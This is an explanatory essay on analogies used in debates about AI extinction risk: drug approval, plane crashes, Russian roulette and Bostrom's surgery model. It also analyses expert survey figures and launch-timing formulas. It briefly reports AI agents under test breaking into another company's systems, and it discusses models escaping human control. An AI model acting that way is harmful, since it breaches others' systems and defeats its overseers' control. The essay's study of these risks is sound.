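# Medical analogies in public arguments about AI risk, and what makes an analogy fair

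## How does an argument by analogy work, and which medical comparisons are made about AI?

Medical analogies in the debate about AI risk compare building advanced AI to a familiar situation in medicine, such as approving a drug or deciding to operate. People on every side use them to call for regulation, defend going ahead, warn against delay, or complain that nobody asked the public.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI and who left Google in 2023, has compared AI to new drugs. Early in October 2026, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he pointed out that a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, before it can sell a new drug, and he estimated that this costs roughly a billion dollars. "That seems like the very least we should have for AI," he said, according to Entrepreneur's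 *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

### Source, target and mapping

In an argument by analogy, such as Hinton's remark, a speaker reasons that because two things are alike in some respects, what is true of one is also true of the other. The familiar case, here a new drug, is called the source, and the case the speaker wants to clarify, here a new AI model, is called the target. A mapping pairs parts of the source with parts of the target. Scholars of metaphor use the same terms. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* gives the standard example from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who noticed that English speakers talk about argument (the target) in the language of war (the source), such as "attacking" a position or "defending" a claim.

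Hinton's mapping, written out, looks like this:

| Source: a new drug | Target: a new AI model |
|---|---|
| The drug maker | The AI company |
| The FDA | A regulator with similar powers, which does not yet exist |
| Evidence from trials | Evidence from safety tests, of a kind still to be settled |
| Sale to patients | Release to the public |
| No sale before approval | No release before approval |

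The last row is the conclusion, and the rows above it do not prove it. The argument also needs a reason why drugs require approval in advance, and that reason has to apply to AI. Hinton gave a reason in an interview with *The Guardian* the same autumn, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. His reason was that regulators learned from thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, not to let a company release a product first and face lawsuits afterwards. If lawsuits would also come too late to repair the harm from AI, the same reason applies and the conclusion has some support.

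A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. Drugs are molecules and AI models are software, but that difference alone doesn't affect the conclusion. A more relevant difference is that an AI model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested, whereas a drug trial puts only the volunteers who take the drug at risk. In July 2026, it came to light that AI that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One of the two models in the test had not yet been released, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A check at the point of release would have come too late for Hugging Face. This disanalogy therefore doesn't favor the companies, since it suggests that the check should come earlier.

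A mapping can also leave out part of its source. Drug makers generally have to show that a medicine works as well as that it is safe, as Financial Express notes in its report of the podcast. On the podcast, Hinton demanded that companies show their systems to be safe. He asked for something different in *The Guardian*, again drawing on the comparison with drugs: statistical evidence that a model "does more good than harm". A model with large benefits and a moderate danger might meet that standard but fail a plain test of safety.

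### Four uses of a comparison

Speakers use comparisons for at least four purposes: to illustrate a claim, argue for a conclusion, frame a choice, or supply a model for regulation. A comparison can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

An analogy needs the least similarity to its subject when it only illustrates a claim. Hinton told *The Guardian* that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that the point of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious, as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* reports. Used this way, the bus only illustrates the claim that the risk is serious, so differences between buses and AI don't weaken that claim.

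The conclusion of an argument by analogy depends on the case chosen for comparison. Hinton thinks nobody should have trusted oil, asbestos and tobacco companies to regulate themselves, and he reasons that the same is true of AI companies. GZERO Media, which doubts that AI threatens civilisation, argued in September 2026 that readers should expect today's alarm to be exaggerated because earlier alarms were. It cited scribes who smashed printing presses, newspapers that warned radio would harm children, and claims that television would rot the brain. Both arguments have the same weakness. Each relies on cases picked to suit its conclusion, and neither list shows how often alarms about new technologies have proved right.

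A frame works earlier than an argument, by shaping what people take the question to be, including which options are open, who decides and what counts as a downside. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The beast metaphor led people to recommend law-and-order measures, while the virus metaphor led them to put more emphasis on public-health-style measures. Most people who read about a virus still favored law and order, but by a smaller majority than those who read about a beast.

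Other comparisons offer an institution to copy. Hinton wants something like the FDA. GZERO Media, despite its doubts about extinction, wants something like a global central bank. Maas mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Trade Organization, the UN's climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN as bodies that people propose as models for international AI governance. Details matter much more in a model to copy than in an illustration. Hinton's FDA comparison illustrates very well the idea that the maker should carry the burden of proof, but it is far from ausable blueprint because it leaves open what a company would have to test and what result would count as a pass.

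Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair for illustrations and frames but too lenient for arguments, whose conclusions may be false. In the copyright suits over AI image generators, for example, the plaintiffs call the models collage tools that hold compressed copies of artists' pictures. Their critics reply that the models store no such copies, and prefer to compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage analogy depends on whether the copies exist, which is a question of fact.

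### September 2026 and its vocabulary

Hinton spoke a month after a dispute within the AI industry reached a very large audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the companies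 and a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, but President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China. The public had no experience of anything like the risk Hubinger described or the proposed slowdown, and comparisons with familiar risks help people judge such unfamiliar claims.

Many people were ready to believe the alarm. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a poll dated 9 September, with roughly 2,300 responses, in which 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. He adds that the pollster, Blue Rose Research, leans Democratic and that a think tank has accused it of asking leading questions. Franzen expects that any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and he worries more about people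 using AI against other people.

Some terms need defining before any comparison can be checked. Hinton says superintelligence simply "means smarter than people". Most arguments about it need a stricter definition, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. No such system is on the market, and CBS News calls the idea still theoretical. Trump has made the term less clear by proposing it as a new name for AI in general. Hinton replied that calling something smarter does not make it smarter. Hubinger also distinguished between present and future systems. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he rated the risk from existing models as low, and his fear was about later ones that might improve themselves and escape human control.

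An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a takeover that left people alive with no further say in their future. The half-joking term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", means a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures people give refer to different events. Financial Express gives Hinton's as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within a few decades. The Daily Beast's *'Godfather of AI' Sounds Alarm on Trump's 'Crazy' Tech Strategy* gives the same range for AI taking over the world, which people might survive. Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying within ten years. Anyone comparing a p(doom) with the death rate of an operation therefore has to say which event the p(doom) refers to.

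The baseline is what would happen if nobody took the risky option. Hinton gave an example on CNN while guessing at how technology executives might justify some deaths. He said driverless cars will kill people, but far fewer than ordinary drivers do. The deaths the cars cause mean little unless we compare them with the road deaths that would happen without the cars. For a patient, the baseline is the course of the untreated disease, which a doctor can often estimate from the records of earlier patients.

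With AI, the baseline is in dispute. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic believe they must build superintelligence themselves because no one else will act responsibly. This assumes a baseline in which somebody worse continues if Anthropic stops. Trump's worry about China has the same form. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes Coxon challenging that premise by asking fellow researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". If the companies can agree to slow down together, the baseline changes, and so does the case for taking the risk now.

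### The four medical comparisons

Hinton compares AI to a drug awaiting approval. The comparison appeals to people who want outside control over AI companies, and people usually use it to argue that a company should have to make its case to a regulator before release.

One medical analogy describes a patient with a fatal disease who could have an operation that may cure it or bring death sooner. People who would build superintelligence despite admitting the danger favour this analogy, with ageing and illness as the disease. They conclude that even a considerable chance of disaster can be worth accepting when the outcome without it is bad enough.

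In the story of the delayed cure, a regulator holds back a medicine that works, and patients die waiting for it. Opponents of a pause in AI development use this story to argue that caution also leads to deaths, because an earlier AI might have helped save people.

Critics who object to the companies' right to take the gamble at all compare AI development to a medical experiment without consent. They argue that researchers may not expose people to a dangerous trial without asking them, so a company may not expose all of humanity to one. Coxon made a similar objection without the medical comparison when he called the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, a workplace chat program. He objects to who makes the decision, and would still object if the odds were better.

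Comparing AI to a drug awaiting approval and comparing it to a delayed cure both draw on drug regulation, but they support opposite conclusions. The first illustrates the risk of approving a harmful drug, and the second the risk of keeping out a useful one. The comparisons to surgery and to an experiment on unwitting subjects differ over consent, which a surgical patient has normally given. A speaker can therefore get much of the way to a conclusion just by choosing the comparison.

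### Their place among AI analogies

Only a small share of the analogies used for AI comes from medicine. Maas's review contains an "atlas" of analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used, grouped by what AI is (13 analogies), how it works (9), how people relate to it (10), what they use it for (15), and what side effects it has (9). These add up to 56, but Maas gives the total as 55, and The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* repeats that figure.

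None of the rows in Maas's list is a drug, an operation, a cure or a medical experiment. The closest examples appear under other categories, with "therapist" as a kind of advisor, "toxin" as a kind of pollutant in the information people rely on, and "steroids" as an image for technology that strengthens human labour. The list dates from 2023, and Maas describes it as non-exhaustive. Making Science Public, which surveys later studies, includes a few medical images, such as AI as a carcinogen and, from learners of English in China, AI as medicine.

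One likely reason for the gap is that most of Maas's entries liken AI to a thing, such as a brain, a tool or a weapon, while the four medical comparisons liken decisions about AI to medical decisions about whether to approve, operate, wait or experiment. Still, the drug comparison resembles the table's entry for AI as a product, which brings product-safety law to mind. Maas warns that such law may fail to address risks that arise while a system is still in development. The other three comparisons are closest to the table's final entry, AI as a driver of global catastrophic or existential risk, which Maas pairs with the question of whether to pause or halt progress towards advanced AI.

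## Is a 10 per cent chance of extinction like a 10 per cent chance of a plane crash?

Hinton's remark about the bus is a variant of an older comparison with a plane. In March 2023 the NBC presenter Lester Holt interviewed Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. Raskin asked Holt to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it say it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing and killing everyone. "Leave me at the gate!" Holt replied, according to a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Video Link*.

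By the autumn of 2026, people were telling the story without the engineers. In *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), a letter to the editor of The Salt Lake Tribune, Kim Johnston asked whether readers would take a trip on a plane with a 10 per cent or greater chance of crashing. On 30 November, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) asked much the same question in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, followed by Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent. Johnston gives the passenger a crash rate, which is much stronger information than Raskin's report that the experts are divided.

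Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, invented a household product for a similar purpose. A salesman offers him the Cursed Microwave, which cooks everything perfectly but paralyses its owners, so that they can never work again. The salesman adds that the company sees a 2 to 25 per cent chance of its microwaves destroying the human race. Smith would show him out and call the FBI. Both ends of the range are real estimates. Smith reports that Sam Altman once gave 2 per cent for extinction, and that Dario Amodei has repeatedly given 25 per cent for AI dooming humanity or for things going "really, really badly".

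As illustrations, both comparisons get something right. A crash rate of 10 per cent would mean 100,000 crashes in every million flights, and no airline could stay in business with even a hundredth of that rate. No appliance maker could sell a product on the salesman's terms either, especially if the maker itself had supplied the odds. The microwave is the better comparison in one respect, because its radiation reaches people who never bought one.

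### The survey behind the number

Raskin took his figure from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in the summer of 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent. The questionnaire asked people for their "current best guesses".

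In one question, AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". It then asked some of them one of two further questions to find out what they meant by the worst category, so neither question's median comes from all 738 respondents.

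| What AI Impacts asked people to put a probability on | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect "(e.g. human extinction)", once such machines exist | 5% |
| "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of later progress in AI | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |

The "half" comes from the top row. On that question 48 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, while a quarter gave zero. Holt correctly reported on air that nearly half of the surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Raskin's plane analogy turned that outcome into a crash that kills everyone, and people who had published at two conferences into the engineers who built the plane. It also left out the quarter who gave zero, whose view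 would matter to a passenger too. Shortening the claim to "half of AI researchers" overstates it further, because about five in six of the invited researchers never answered.

The general question about extinction or disempowerment doesn't support the phrase. Its median answer was 5 per cent, so at least half of those who answered put the risk at or below that. Only the question about losing control had a median of 10 per cent. AI Impacts noted that this is inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The group suggested that the result might be due to chance differences between the subsets of respondents, or to people's tendency to find a more specific story more believable.

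In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts guessed that many respondents who answered "extremely bad" had extinction in mind, because the extinction questions drew similar answers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, is more cautious in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that even the extinction questions include severe disempowerment, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what people fear. A plane crash has no counterpart to disempowerment, in which everyone could survive but lose control of their future.

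For the much larger 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. According to a passage that IFLScience quotes, the 38 per cent is for the "extremely bad" question. That is the question behind Raskin's "half", so the share had fallen by ten percentage points. The general extinction question again had a median of 5 per cent. The mean of its 1,321 answers was 16.2 per cent, higher than the median because a minority of answers were very high.

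According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines turned that median into the claim that researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A median is only the middle answer, so it doesn't show that researchers agree.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the figures. The group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general extinction question, the median had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 answers were 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent were 25 per cent or higher.

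Raskin's "half" is therefore about right for the people who replied in 2024, more than a year after he said it, if the crash stands for disempowerment as well as extinction. The comparison with the plane's engineers is still a problem, because the researchers who most resemble them work at the leading AI companies, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few of those researchers. The companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws names.

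### Counted, measured and judged probabilities

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of flights. It applies to tomorrow's flight because the aircraft, crew and rules will be much like those of the past million flights.

A drug trial produces a smaller count. Suppose that 300 of 3,000 patients who take a new drug get severe headaches. The rate is 10 per cent, and the usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about one percentage point either way. Researchers would compare this rate with the rate among patients who took a placebo, since some people would have had headaches anyway. The trial also gives a rough upper limit on the rate of any harm that didn't occur in it. A rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients, so if none of the 3,000 has a stroke, the true rate of strokes from the drug is probably below 1 in 1,000.

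Neither calculation is possible for extinction by AI. Nobody has yet run a superintelligence, so there is no number of trials to divide by, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it. A p(doom) is a person's judgement, based on arguments about how AI will behave, evidence from present systems and guesses about how governments will respond. Those reasons may be good, but there is no agreed formula for turning them into a percentage.

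| | Crash rate | Side-effect rate | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A count over millions of flights | A count over the patients in a trial | One person's weighing of evidence and argument |
| Why experts differ | They use different years or aircraft types | They studied different patients, or chance intervened | They make different assumptions about AI and about people |
| How to check it | Keep counting | Run a larger trial | Score the same person's forecasts on other questions |

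A good record on nearer questions earns a forecaster some trust, though nobody has a record on anything close to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, practised forecasters and the public for specific predictions and later scores them. Bloomberg considers its forecasts the best effort available. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone, as Insider.gr reports it, is that nobody knows, that it probably won't, and that the odds are still worryingly high.

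Comparing a p(doom) to the chance of a plane crash therefore makes a judgement look like a measured frequency. Unlike a crash rate, a judgement can change with the way the question is asked. Grace describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave ordinary percentages. Grace replies that this is only one surprising result so far, and that someone who really means 0.0001 per cent would round to 0 or 1, not to 5. This is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't settle how much of the number comes from the form of the question.

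AI Impacts' respondents also contradict themselves in aggregate on a question unrelated to extinction. In the 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio, but they gave the same odds to the automation of every occupation only by 2098, though the two events sound nearly alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that researchers who answer are unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

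Grace defends the survey against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to answer it. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everybody else, 5 per cent. This is fairly good evidence against the suspicion, but it also weakens the comparison with aircraft engineers, whose 10 per cent is frightening because they have inspected the plane.

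*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers and found that their answers clustered around 10 per cent, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The models learned from text in which people quote the 10 per cent figure, so the similarity of their answers is weak evidence about the risk.

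A crash rate also has a clear unit, the flight, while statements about AI risk often use different units or none. Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes Hubinger's period to "this decade", which ends about six years before the one he meant.

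The yearly risk depends on the period the estimate covers. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is a little over 1 per cent a year, and over a century it is about 0.1 per cent a year. The plane analogy puts the whole 10 per cent into a single flight, which makes the danger feel more immediate than the estimate implies, although a 1 per cent yearly chance of everyone dying would hardly be acceptable either.

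Williams's 70 per cent is a forecast of what happens if governments and companies do nothing, so it could fall sharply if they act. Aviation has no equivalent of this condition. A reader commenting on *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspects that some optimists give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or curb the technology. Such estimates would be a poor argument against regulation because they already assume it.

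### Critics of the number

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which analysts derive from more than a century of safety data. She doesn't think averaging helps, because the median of baseless numbers is also baseless. She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Even the 2023 survey paper reports that its experts show signs of being poor forecasters.

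Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* adds an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She says that scientific claims must be possible to disprove, and that predictions of extinction include so few details that they are hard to test as events unfold.

These critics are right that the percentage is not a measurement. Shendruk goes further and calls the number meaningless, but that doesn't follow, because even a poorly founded judgement shows that the person who made it would not rule the danger out. Hinton accepts the critics' premise. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he told the BBC, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but he thought 10 per cent not unreasonable and said that people should obviously be cautious.

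Alex Kantrowitz, in his newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and likens the predictions to science fiction. He also says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely, and cites the break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together. These views are consistent, because if nobody can quantify a risk, nobody can say that it is negligible.

Grace's general case for using judgements is that governments are betting on a guess about harms and benefits whether they regulate a technology or let it rush ahead. She prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She regards the forecasts as rough, and says that urgent further analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Researchers may also agree on policy without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound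 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Multiplying a probability by the number of people at risk gives the expected deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction comes to 830 million expected deaths. If that estimate were a thousand times too high, the true risk would be 0.01 per cent, or 830,000 expected deaths, which no regulator would accept from a consumer product. If it were a million times too high, the expected deaths would fall to 830, roughly the passengers on two or three large airliners. The critics' doubts about method therefore change the conclusion that the risk matters only if the true risk is several orders of magnitude lower. Karger's experiment is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but not to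 assume it.

The reply is also limited, because ignorance doesn't make a risk either small or large, and anyone can attach 10 per cent to an invented disaster. Only evidence and argument about AI, such as how agents behave in tests, can separate AI risk from an arbitrary fear, and adding a percentage doesn't strengthen that case.

Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so interviewers gasp at a number instead of asking where it comes from. This explains why Hubinger's figure spread so easily and is a good reason to question him harder, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Shendruk suspects that somebody profits from the alarm. Kantrowitz answers that calls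 for pauses threaten the companies' growth and their plans to sell shares, which would make the warnings very bad marketing.

The plane analogy also draws on a fear of flying. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people see flying as more dangerous than driving when it isn't. A 10 per cent chance of a car crash would probably sound less alarming.

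### Staying at home, or buying an ordinary microwave

Better numbers would not make either comparison fair, because both leave out most of what a person would weigh. Holt can say "leave me at the gate" because the gate is safe and he loses only a trip, and nobody mentions where the plane is going. Refugees board overcrowded boats when staying is bad enough, so the decision to board depends on how bad it is to stay as well as on the crash rate.

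No individual can opt out of the risk from AI the way a passenger can refuse to board a plane, which makes the real situation worse than the passenger's. Humanity as a whole could hold off, but it might forgo medical advances or leave the technology to less careful developers. The size of these drawbacks is disputed, and the plane analogy leaves them out without justification. The risk with AI should also be compared with the risk without it, since people could start a pandemic or a nuclear war without any help from AI.

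The 2022 survey behind Raskin's number also covered good outcomes, but Raskin used only the bad end of its scale. On average, respondents gave a 24 per cent chance to an extremely good long-run outcome, 26 per cent to a good one and 14 per cent to an extremely bad one. Including the whole scale doesn't only help the optimists, because on these figures the plane analogy also overstates the chance of success. A plane that doesn't crash normally reaches its destination, but respondents gave only 50 per cent to good outcomes in total and the rest to neutral and bad ones.

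The Cursed Microwave is one-sided in a different way. The buyer could get an ordinary microwave that heats food well, so choosing the cursed one would risk human extinction for only slightly better meals. Smith knows that this leaves out the developers' reasons, and he gives two: someone else will build the technology if they don't, and it might greatly lengthen human life.

The salesman could add that a less scrupulous rival will sell a worse cursed microwave next month. This might excuse his company for making one, if its model really is safer, but Smith would still have a reason to call the FBI, which could stop both firms. Writing in March 2026, Smith thought that a voluntary pause wide enough to matter was impossible to coordinate. Six months later, Amodei and Altman both endorsed a slower pace, which is far from a pause but makes "impossible" look too strong.

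The hope of a longer life changes the comparison more. If the microwave could also cure its owner of a fatal disease that no ordinary appliance could treat, the buyer would be like a patient considering a dangerous operation.

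## Is building superintelligence more like Russian roulette or like risky surgery?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has worked out the comparison with a patient facing risky surgery in numbers. He offers it as a replacement for the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player loads one round into a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger with the gun to his own head.

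Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy published an article titled "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette" in the magazine *Nautilus* in August 2023. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that they use the comparison. He also cites remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made at a media roundtable in Geneva in April 2024.

A Russian roulette player with one round in six chambers has about a 17 per cent chance of dying, which is within Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent for AI. In one respect the comparison is too mild, since the player risks only his own life. But like the plane analogy, it leaves out any reason to take the risk, because the player gains nothing by playing and would be no worse off if he refused.

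### The heart patient

Bostrom disputes that last point, arguing that forgoing superintelligence wouldn't make anyone safe, because some 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will follow within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

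He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, she might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation has a much higher risk of killing her at once, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Her choice depends on how she feels about risk, how much she values distant years, how much better her life would be after the operation, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

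| Source: the heart patient | Target: superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Heart disease | Ageing, illness and every other present cause of death |
| The operation | The launch of superintelligence |
| Death on the operating table | AI kills everyone |
| More years in better health | Much longer and better lives, through new medicine |
| A better surgeon later | Safety research that lowers the risk of a launch |
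| The patient | Everyone alive today |

The surgery analogy fits badly on time scale, because the patient has months to live, while Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. On his figures, about 12 per cent of the people alive today would die during a five-year wait, whereas the patient would almost certainly not survive it. Waiting for a better surgeon is therefore a much more realistic option for humanity than for her.

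A surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died, but there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has launched one. An operation also happens on one day, whereas superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and releases. Bostrom concedes this, but treats the launch as a single event to keep his calculation simple.

### Now or never

In his first model, the only options are to launch now or never. The 40 years are roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the global median age, a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (one divided by the rate). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

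Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. The average person can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. A launch gives an average of 1,260 years at a risk of 10 per cent, and still gives 42 years at 97 per cent.

The general version allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Dividing quality by the death rate gives life expectancy adjusted for quality, which is q₀/m₀ without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with one. Launching gives the larger figure if

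x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains these thresholds:

| Quality of life after a launch | Highest risk, if people then live 1,400 more years | Highest risk, if they live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

In the right-hand column superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. If life gets no better, the threshold then falls to a third, still well above 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, an extra four and a half years would be enough to offset the risk, since 0.9 × 44.5 is just over 40.

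That result is a reason to doubt the model, because it implies that a healthy person with 40 years left should accept a 1 in 10 chance of dying tonight in exchange for five more years at the end of life. Few people would, because most care more about the next few decades than about extra years in old age. The model gives every year equal weight and includes only years and their quality.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. If a launch added 20 years for everyone, someone with 5 years left would break even at a risk of 80 per cent, and someone with 60 years left at 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that interests conflict in this way. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. Unlike surgery, which each patient can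 accept or refuse, a launch would affect everyone at the same time.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

Bostrom's second model adds the option of waiting. The risk starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it by a fixed fraction g each year. A later launch is safer, but more of the people alive today die before it happens. The launch date that gives them the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

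where r = −ln(1 − g) is the rate of safety progress in continuous form. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

For example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting another year then lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the launch, so waiting also loses about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best time to launch is close.

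At this rate of progress, the best time comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent from any higher level. That takes 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If it starts at 10 per cent, the best time is immediately. But if safety research could halve the risk every year, the formula gives a wait of about 19 months from the same 10 per cent, until the risk reaches 3.4 per cent.

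The longest waits make sense when progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, the work is soon finished, and if there is none, a delay achieves nothing. A patient, for example, has no reason to postpone surgery if surgeons aren't getting any better.

### What moves the answer

Bostrom then applies discounting, which values a year less the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is now worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, down from 35 times, and the threshold in the now-or-never model falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

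A better quality of life, by contrast, is a reason not to delay, since delay postpones the improvement. Bostrom also allows for the diminishing value of extra years, so ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

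The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the third adds one assumption to those of the column before it.

| Risk at the start | Yearly cut in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good after launch | Extra years also lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
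| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
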